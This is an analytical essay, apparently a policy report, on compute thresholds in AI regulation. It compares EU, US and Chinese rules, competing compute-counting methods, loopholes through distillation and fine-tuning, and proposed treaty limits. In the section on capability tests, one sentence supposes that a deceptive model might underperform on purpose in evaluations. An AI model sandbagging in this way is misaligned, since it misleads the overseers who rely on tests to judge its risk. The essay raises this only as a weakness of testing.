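The 10^23 FLOP threshold also benefits researchers. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A lab with eight H100s could have passed that threshold in about five weeks. In the final guidelines, the Commission explains that several of the smaller models used to justify the draft figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models it wanted to cover.

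The research exemption protects companies less if they intend to sell the model. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and it expects companies to notify it of a 10^25 FLOP model before that run starts. It also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company relies on the model for a process essential to a service it sells. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a company could still challenge this reading at the EU's Court of Justice, for example by arguing that a model still in training is only a research project.

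In the United States, almost all academic work falls below the thresholds. New York's legislature also exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. California's revenue test would not exempt the largest universities, some of which take in billions of dollars a year, but no university is likely to use 70 million H100-hours on one model. China's regulation excludes research institutions that do not offer their models to the public.

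### A legal filing and a compute statement

A developer's notification to the Commission gives one total for one model, while a good compute statement in a paper covers the whole project. If the developer in the earlier sample statement had to file a compute figure with the Commission, it would report only the final run's 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and explain the calculation. It would probably leave out the other 30,000 GPU-hours, because they were used to train separate models or to run experiments that the researchers learned from but that didn't contribute directly to the final model.

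A notification can be a forecast made before training starts, whereas authors write a compute statement after the experiments and can take the compute hours from their logs.

A single compute total would be of little use to someone trying to replicate the work, even if it were public. Regulators would also have trouble using many papers' compute statements, because a total that combines several models doesn't show whether any one of them crossed a threshold.

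Confidentiality also limits who can find mistakes. Only officials can check a confidential notification, and they may have little to compare it with, whereas any reader could notice the conflicting figures from He and colleagues.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers send regulators an itemised report that auditors could check. For each activity, such as preparing data, pretraining, fine-tuning or testing, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and give the resulting cost and compute. The developer would also have to justify any estimate or exemption. Casper et al. compare the report to the financial records that companies already file with regulators.

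An itemised report would give officials some of the detail that readers get from a good paper. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it would add work for developers and require them to share sensitive information. The security risk of sharing that information is the more serious drawback, because the report would show how a developer divides its compute between stages of training, which is more useful to a competitor than a single total.

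## Which runs should count toward a legal threshold?

Whether a project exceeds a legal threshold can depend on which of its runs count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model's final training run, 3 × 10^24 for branches (alternative versions of the model) that it discarded, and 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data with a model. The final run is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the whole project, at 1.2 × 10^25, is above it. Only the broadest of the published counting rules would put this project over the threshold.

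### Seven principles for a broad count

Casper and colleagues argue for counting almost everything. They propose seven principles, which cover the money a project costs as well as its compute:

1. Count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system. This includes preparing data, discarded work and training any teacher model, meaning a model whose outputs the new one learns from. Under a narrower count, developers could move work into whatever category the rules leave out.
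2. Leave out the compute behind open resources that already existed. Records of how other people made them are often poor, and anyone can start from them for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data. Otherwise a company could stay under a threshold by doing less of it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. A developer that pays to use another company's model can estimate the compute from the price.
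5. Require the itemised report described in the previous section, so that auditors can check the estimates and exemptions.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and apply the law to anyone who passes either. Data from human writers is expensive but takes no compute, while synthetic data is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer facing only one threshold could switch between them.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because the technology changes quickly.

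The exemption for open resources needs a limit, because a company could otherwise publish a half-trained model, resume training it and exclude the compute used for the first half. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators should still count the compute used for anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

The exemption for safety work is harder to apply. Training a model to refuse criminal requests would qualify. But if a company trains refusals and general helpfulness in the same stage, that stage also makes the model more capable, so its compute would have to count. Casper and colleagues expect some developers to pass off ordinary work as safety work, so they want developers to justify each exemption in the itemised report.

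Two of the other principles conflict with how lawmakers have worked so far. One would cover models that pass either threshold, but California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only new models that passed both. The other calls for quarterly updates, which would be impractical in the EU because it allows three months for objections to each change.

### Narrower rules

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, recommends a much narrower count. It treats compute as a stand-in for capability, so it leaves out operations that add nothing to the final model. It excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them, and recomputation because it only saves memory.

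If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would also have the company report only the best of them in each six-month period. A chat model and a separately trained safety filter would count as two models, even if customers always use them together. If a company combined separately trained models and then trained them further as one, the compute used to train all of them would count.

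The European Commission takes a position between the two. It counts whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, with the exclusions listed in the previous section. Its guidelines do not mention discarded branches, but they exclude experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something, which would cover most discarded branches. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts only if the data is private, because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text.

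| Does it count? | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | No | Not if they only taught the staff something | Yes |
| Recomputation | No | No | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Not addressed | Yes, if private | Yes, unless it was already openly available |
| Training a teacher model | Not addressed | No | Yes, unless the teacher was already openly available |
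| Fine-tuning by another company | Not addressed | Makes that company a provider if it takes over a third of the original compute | Counts toward that company's total |

Casper and colleagues say the Commission agrees with them about teacher models, but they cite the draft guidelines from spring 2025. The final version, published that July, leaves out the training of teacher models.

Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla proposed a further rule in a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* like the earlier paper by Heim and Koessler. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating synthetic data that could train any model meets neither condition, so they would leave it out even if the data is private.

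### The invented project under each rule

| Rule | What counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | Final run | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Final run; synthetic data unclear | 8 or 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Final run, if the synthetic data is reusable | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| European Commission | Final run and private synthetic data | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
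| Casper and colleagues | Everything | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

Small changes to the project would change these answers. Some developers average the parameters of several versions of a model to get a better one. If the company did this with its branches instead of discarding them, the Commission would count them, and the Commission's total would rise to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If 2 × 10^24 FLOP of the company's work had been purely for safety, the broad count would be exactly 10^25 FLOP, and so not above it.

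Recomputation could matter just as much. If the company calculated 8 × 10^24 with the usual formula but used recomputation throughout the model, its chips performed 1.07 × 10^25 operations in the final run. Of these groups, only Casper and colleagues would count the extra work. The narrower rules seem right here, because counting repeated work would put a lab with too little memory closer to the threshold than one that trained an identical model on better hardware.

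Measurement error is as large as some of these differences. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the hardware method and the operation count differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the hardware method gave 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP for the final run, the company would be above the threshold by one method and below it by the other. Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, here 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission lets providers choose either method and allows a 30% margin, so a company that reported 9 × 10^24 in good faith might have used up to 1.17 × 10^25.

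### Objections to counting everything

A broad count would take more work. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects even to counting synthetic data. It argues that only part of a generated dataset usually ends up in the training data, and that developers cannot isolate the compute behind that part. But the Commission's rule covers discarded examples too, so a developer would only need to record how much compute the generation jobs used. A dataset that a company uses for several models is harder to count, because the guidelines don't explain how to divide its compute among them.

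To reduce the burden, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of any activities that together take less than 20% of training compute. This allowance is generous, because a model that took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could be counted as 10^25.

Projects also overlap, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can cleanly assign basic research to one model. They rely on itemised reports to show how a developer allocated it. A company with several models in development could count the compute from shared research toward whichever model was furthest from the threshold. An auditor would need to see the accounts for all of the models to detect this.

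The most serious objection is that a broad count penalises exploration. A company that tested ten ideas before releasing a modest model could pass the threshold, while one that produced the same model in a single run would not. A company that found a dangerous flaw halfway through training might also hesitate to start again, since both attempts would count. The exemption for safety work might not cover the second attempt, because it would also train the model's ordinary capabilities.

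A broad count would also bring projects with smaller final runs up to a given threshold. For the Olmo 3 models, the whole project took 5.6 times the GPU-hours of the final runs. If the ratio in FLOP were similar, a project with a final run of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^25. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep covering roughly the same models, and no single adjustment would suit every developer, because the ratios vary so much.

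### Objections to counting only the final run

If a rule covers only the final run, developers have an incentive to move work out of it. They could generate better training data, train a teacher model, or call the first half of a long run an experiment. The invented company could use another 10^25 FLOP to generate synthetic data without changing its count.

A definition that counts only the training step can miss most of the compute used to develop a system. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move and then trained on the results. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training 10^11, so counting just the training would leave out 99.8% of the compute. The researchers would count both, because the games depended on the program's current skill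 and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of language models' training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, teacher models and training in reasoning, all of which can take substantial compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute after pretraining.

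The Commission's general rule deals with both sets of objections fairly well. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning make the final model more capable, which is a good reason to count them. A branch that only taught the staff something affects the model much less directly. An abandoned branch may look the same in a summary as an early stage of the final run, but an auditor with the training logs could check whether the final run started from the branch's saved parameters. A developer could therefore report discarded branches as a separate item that doesn't count toward the threshold, much as an author lists development compute separately from the reported runs.

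### Teacher models

The Commission's exclusion of teacher models is harder to defend. Suppose the invented company generated its synthetic data with a private teacher model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission would count the 10^24 FLOP used to generate the data but not the teacher's training, so the total would stay at 9 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would count 3.2 × 10^25.

Training a model on a teacher's outputs in this way is called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never launch it, and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, but it is unclear whether generating training data is one of them. The Commission could still designate the smaller model if it found out how capable the model was.

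There is a reasonable argument for the exclusion, although the guidelines do not give one. A company might distil one large model into five small ones for phones and laptops. If the teacher's 2 × 10^25 FLOP counted toward each small model's total, all five would be above the threshold, even if none was nearly as capable as the teacher. If the company also sells the teacher, it already has duties for that model.

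Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. The first would apply the duties to any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold. This would cover the unreleased teacher, if the regulator learned that it existed, but it would also cover the five small models. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

The evidence for a factor of ten is weak. It comes partly from how much smaller distilled models are than their teachers. Orca, for example, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but that doesn't show that Orca was equally capable. In the data that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models used 60% less compute than other models with the same performance. That would justify a threshold of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, not 10^24.

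Even the broadest count leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model that another developer has released openly, so a company could distil a powerful open model and count only its own compute. Casper and colleagues accept this because everyone else can use the same model.

### Fine-tuning by another company

A company that modifies someone else's model usually doesn't know how much compute the original took. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a modifier that can neither find out nor estimate that figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier that exceeds the limit on a model with systemic risk takes on the full duties for such models.

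The draft guidelines in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) had a further rule for models that started below 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who modified such a model and knew its original compute would have added the compute they used, and the duties would have applied if the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The industry submission objected that a small company could cross the threshold with a trivial change, and might avoid minor safety improvements for that reason. The final rules for modifiers do not include this rule.

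This leaves a gap when one company further trains another's model. Suppose the invented company trains a model on public data alone, with a count of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases it. Another company then trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The combined compute is 1.05 × 10^25, but neither company has to notify the Commission, because the first is below the threshold and the second used 31% of the original compute. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to do so.

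With one modifier, the gap affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. For a smaller original, the modifier would have to add more than a third of the original compute to bring the total above 10^25. The modifier would then become a provider, and the guidelines' rule on reused parameters seems to require it to count the original compute as well. Several companies could bring a smaller original above 10^25 by each adding just under a third in turn. This would be an expensive way to avoid the rules, but it could also happen unintentionally.

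Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower limit, counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Under that limit, the second company's work would count. They proposed this for President Biden's executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They did not want to count all fine-tuning, because Hugging Face already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and few of the changes were large enough to matter.

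They derived the 15% from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of how a language model's loss falls as compute grows. They took a 2% drop in loss as the smallest reliable improvement and calculated how much more compute it would take:

(1 ÷ 0.98)^(1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more

This seems to misapply the exponent. In *Chinchilla*'s formula, part of the loss never disappears, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the rest. A 2% drop in the total loss would take far more than 14.4% extra compute, so the limit should be higher by their own standard. The Commission's one-third rule may be closer to what they wanted, though loss on general text is a poor measure of fine-tuning that targets one dangerous skill.

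### Gaps that better counting would not close

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two more techniques that let a developer get more capability from the same training compute. The first is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the larger version. This saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The EU would probably count the compute from both stages, but the total could still be below 10^25 FLOP for a model that would have exceeded that threshold if trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

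The second technique is to use more compute on each request, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can make up for training with about 100 times less compute. They would convert the extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and add it to the total. But a customer can often decide how long a model works on a question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. They also acknowledge that regulators would find this hard to monitor, and that the cost of each request limits how far developers can go.

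Each technique's discount would need its own evidence and would soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition encourages developers to design around it, and that new training methods can appear in less than a year, so they prefer a general test to a list of techniques. Their test also has a gap, because a developer could use unlimited compute to produce synthetic data without counting it, as long as other models could use the data.

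## Do the disclosed figures support compute thresholds?

The disclosed figures support a compute threshold as a first filter, if regulators revise it often and attach mainly light duties to it. They don't support 10^26 FLOP as the test of a frontier model, because some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less compute. If efficiency keeps improving at recent rates, 10^25 FLOP could be just as outdated within a year or two.

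### The case for a first filter

In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. A developer can calculate it cheaply, and can estimate it before training because companies plan large runs carefully. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, while a test of the finished model would come too late for that. Using more compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. With a given training method, a developer can't reduce compute much without making the model worse, but it could train a model to do badly on a particular test.

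The weak point in the case for compute thresholds is the link between compute and risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually comes with greater capability, and greater capability usually brings greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors accumulate. If each of the three had a strength of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and compute would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk.

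Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only to decide which models to scrutinize. A company whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safety measures the company had to keep. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a simple threshold of 45 million monthly users to determine which platforms must assess their risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

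How accurate a compute threshold needs to be depends on what it requires of developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that registering a model with the government is a small burden on a company, so including a harmless model does little damage. A ban on releasing the model would need much better evidence. The paper argues that cost and compute may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

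### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker accepts that FLOP has practical advantages, since the count doesn't depend on the hardware, and cloud providers might be able to infer it. But Hooker objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can know where to set a fixed threshold. At the time, no law using 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP included a justification for that figure.

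Researchers can predict a model's loss from its compute fairly well, but not its specific abilities. Hooker notes that coding ability has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. A compute threshold can also fail to single out risky models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the biological threshold in President Biden's executive order sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

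Hooker also points to small models that outperform much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon with 180 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters instead of compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24, so Llama had 4% of the parameters but used 19% of the compute. Llama was still more efficient, but by much less than the difference in parameters implies.

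Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which is to select models for further testing. As Hooker says, two models with the same FLOP count can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training, but the further tests can tell them apart. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

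Their reply works for harmless models above the threshold but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to test. Hooker warned that smaller models would escape audits in this way as they improved. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but only if officials find out how capable it is. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many important models fall below the threshold, and there was little evidence on that in 2024.

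### Frontier models below 10^26

When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could argue that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models advanced the frontier with under 10^26 FLOP, so this is no longer a safe assumption.

Heim and Koessler put the 2024 frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and noted that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the frontier would have reached roughly 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Some of Anthropic's frontier models were still in or below the 2024 range.

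A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed models that a first filter is meant to catch. According to ITHome, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. It expects the lower threshold to bring more of its own models under regulation, which suggests that several of them fall between the two figures. But the disclosure gives only an upper limit, so some capable models could also be below 10^25.

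David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he said that this threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

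Kaplan published Anthropic's figure four days later. The gap may be a hundredfold for the largest models, but it is less than tenfold for some frontier models. Sacks has a better point about the future. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Within about four years, many well-funded startups could afford such a run. A law that also tests for company size, as California's does, can exempt them however much compute they use.

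### How far a fixed threshold drifts

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a given model with a sixth of the compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP now | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
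| Compute to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Rent for the first model at $2 per H100-hour | $14 million | $2.3 million | $390,000 |

If hardware also became cheaper at the rate above, the cost after two years would be about $200,000. To keep covering the same level of capability, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, close to the 10^23 it uses to recognise ordinary general-purpose models.

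At this rate, the tenfold cut that Anthropic recommends would offset about 15 months of progress. If Vladimir Nesov's estimate of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series is right, a competitor could match those models with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 13 months.

The sixfold rate is uncertain, which makes the drift uncertain too. At threefold a year, the two-year change would be ninefold instead of 36-fold. These estimates also depend on the compute attributed to each model. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models, as they apparently did for Claude, the true gains could be larger. A rate measured across leading developers also may not apply to a small company that lacks their unpublished methods.

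Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains only as a limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If society gets better at defending itself, a capability that was dangerous in 2026 may be less so in 2028. A regulator who wants to keep the number of models above the threshold manageable would raise it instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the number growing faster each year.

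The forecast dates from April 2025, and the count would be lower if developers made progress with smaller runs. Even so, lawmakers have to decide whether the threshold should identify a fixed level of capability or whatever is at the frontier, because the two aims conflict. The EU Act does some of both, since it sets a fixed number but defines the models it is meant to cover by comparison with the most advanced ones.

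### Compute used after training

A training threshold does not count the compute used to run a model. Suppose a model has 10 billion active parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per answer. One answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If a user generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best, the total is 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 50 million such requests. One user can therefore get much better results with too little compute for a regulator to notice.

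*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. It predicts that a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute would waste most of it, because performance levels off until researchers find ways to use more. But researchers have found some ways, and the paper cites results on ARC Prize's reasoning puzzles that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute.

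Heim and Koessler cite estimates by other researchers that improvements after pretraining could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. They propose a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, so a regulator worried about capabilities at 10^26 FLOP would set the threshold at 10^25. The buffer is sensible, but algorithms improving sixfold a year would use it up in 15 months, even if inference methods did not improve.

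They also recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Newer figures make this recommendation hard to defend. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives pretraining loss and scores on Anthropic's capability index for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
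| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because it had much more reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models. The link from loss to capability, the middle one in Heim and Koessler's chain, has become much less reliable since they wrote. Counting reinforcement learning compute, as the EU and California do, only partly solves this, because the same amount of compute can add different amounts of capability at different stages of training.

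### Thresholds that move

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile, so that regulators examined the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. The EU already uses a relative threshold for the risk of poverty, which it sets at 60% of median income so that it changes as incomes change.

Deciding which models to rank is difficult. In a list of 500 major models, the top 5% is 25 models. If the list included the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, the top 5% would be more than 4,000. A developer also can't know before training whether its model will be in the top 5% of that year's releases, so a percentile works better for auditing finished models than for requiring precautions during training. Regulators could use the previous year's cut-off, but it would be a year out of date.

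Heim and Koessler mention a simpler rule that would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. Sacks attributes 10^27 FLOP to leading models, so the threshold would be 10^26, which would again miss some of Anthropic's frontier models. The threshold would also rise whenever one company exceeded the previous largest run, even while others reached the frontier with less compute.

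Thresholds could also use effective compute, which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP today would count as 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP by the standard of two years ago. But the result depends on how the improvement is measured. GPT-4.5 would have more effective compute than o3 if judged by loss, but less if judged by the capability index. Partly for this reason, Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation.

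Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers limit pretraining loss. Each would commit not to pass a shared limit, based on loss and other measures, until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limit would account for improvements in pretraining algorithms. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks to limiting loss, summarised by oaoage. Loss doesn't show gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change the figure by altering their training or the test's format. A limit would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

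### Capability tests and company size

Capability tests are a more direct measure of risk than compute is. But a test may miss a dangerous ability because the testers asked the wrong questions, and small changes in wording can change a model's answers. A company could also train its model to do badly on a known test, or a deceptive model might underperform on purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) rejects tests as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every risk. Tests also cost more than a FLOP calculation, so a regulator still needs a way to decide which models to test.

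That decision could depend on the company instead of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models, since near-identical versions of one model could otherwise face the same checks repeatedly. California and New York already combine compute with a revenue test of $500 million. Revenue doesn't change when a company needs less compute to train a model or uses more for each answer. But a revenue test can miss a new company with billions in investment and few customers, and it would cover a large retailer with harmless models unless the law had a second condition.

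A threshold based on a developer's yearly spending on research and development would cover the experiments, synthetic data and teacher models that a compute count for one run can leave out. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI, which would give regulators some of the figures such a rule needs. The rule would still miss a small team that distils or copies a dangerous model.

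The most practical combination is probably a test of developer size with a low compute threshold. A large developer would have to report any model above, say, 10^24 FLOP and test the more capable ones, while a startup would report only models above a higher threshold. This would have covered the Claude models that fell below a 10^26 threshold, unless some took less than 10^24. Reporting would be a modest burden for large developers if the report was short.

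### Would a compute cap stop new algorithms?

Some people want to cap compute to slow AI development, but efficiency gains weaken a cap because developers can do more within it. A cap might also slow those gains if researchers need large experiments to discover better algorithms. Peter Barnett examined this possibility in a 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

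Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware, then checked which would have fit under various compute caps. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that used on the order of 10^21 FLOP. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he also found that the compute used to develop the more resource-intensive innovations was doubling every year.

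The estimates rely on compute statements in papers, which often leave out pilots and failed runs. Some innovations therefore probably took more compute than reported, and a cap would have stopped more than half of those on Barnett's list. The list also contains only published ideas that worked well enough for a leading developer to adopt. Someone may have invented a technique on eight GPUs, but its value may have become clear only when a larger lab tested it at scale. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would look for experiments that need less compute, so some of the innovations that exceeded it might have appeared anyway, perhaps later. The list covers pretraining, and the results could differ for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

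### Proposed international limits

Several groups have proposed treaties with much stricter limits than any current law, mostly to prevent the development of superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten list the numerical limits in four of these proposals. One is the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

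| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware prohibited above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
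| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The hardware limits matter because a small facility can do a large run if it has enough time. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten months, and 16 would need five years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment, so satellites would probably miss it.

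Anthropic's disclosure makes such treaties harder to enforce, as backslashN and others pointed out on LessWrong, because a secret project needs fewer chips if a frontier model takes less compute than people thought. Nesov replied that the most dangerous capabilities may still need a lot of compute. He guessed that newer algorithms would cut the compute for a model like the first Fable 5 to 10^26 FLOP, about a third of his earlier estimate. 10,000 H100s could do that in ten months. If the requirement fell another tenfold, 1,000 H100s would be enough, and a data center that size has cooling units that look much like those on a hospital or supermarket.

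### What a 10^22 limit would mean for ordinary research

Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues propose to start monitoring. Many academic projects use that much compute in total, but few use it in a single run.

| Project | Whole project | One model or run |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-scan models (Ye and colleagues) | About 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 FLOP (larger selected model) |
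| Training agents (He and colleagues) | About 9 × 10^22 FLOP | At least 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP (one 8-billion-parameter run) |
| Olmo 3 (Morrison and colleagues) | About 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Unknown; all final runs together took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

(The project totals assume 40% utilisation, and the Olmo 3 figures also assume H100s.)

The project by He and colleagues used nine times the monitoring limit in total, but its 8-billion-parameter run used only about one-fortieth of that limit. The work was post-training, which Scher and colleagues would prohibit above 10^23 FLOP. Given the uncertainty in the disclosed figure of 61,000 GPU-hours, the project total could exceed that limit too, although the 8-billion-parameter run used about 1/400 of it. Someone who had only the total could conclude that the treaty would ban the study, when it might not even require monitoring.

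Olmo 3's final runs together exceed the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. But those runs produced several models, and the published totals don't show whether any single run would have been illegal, because that depends on how the compute was divided among the runs.

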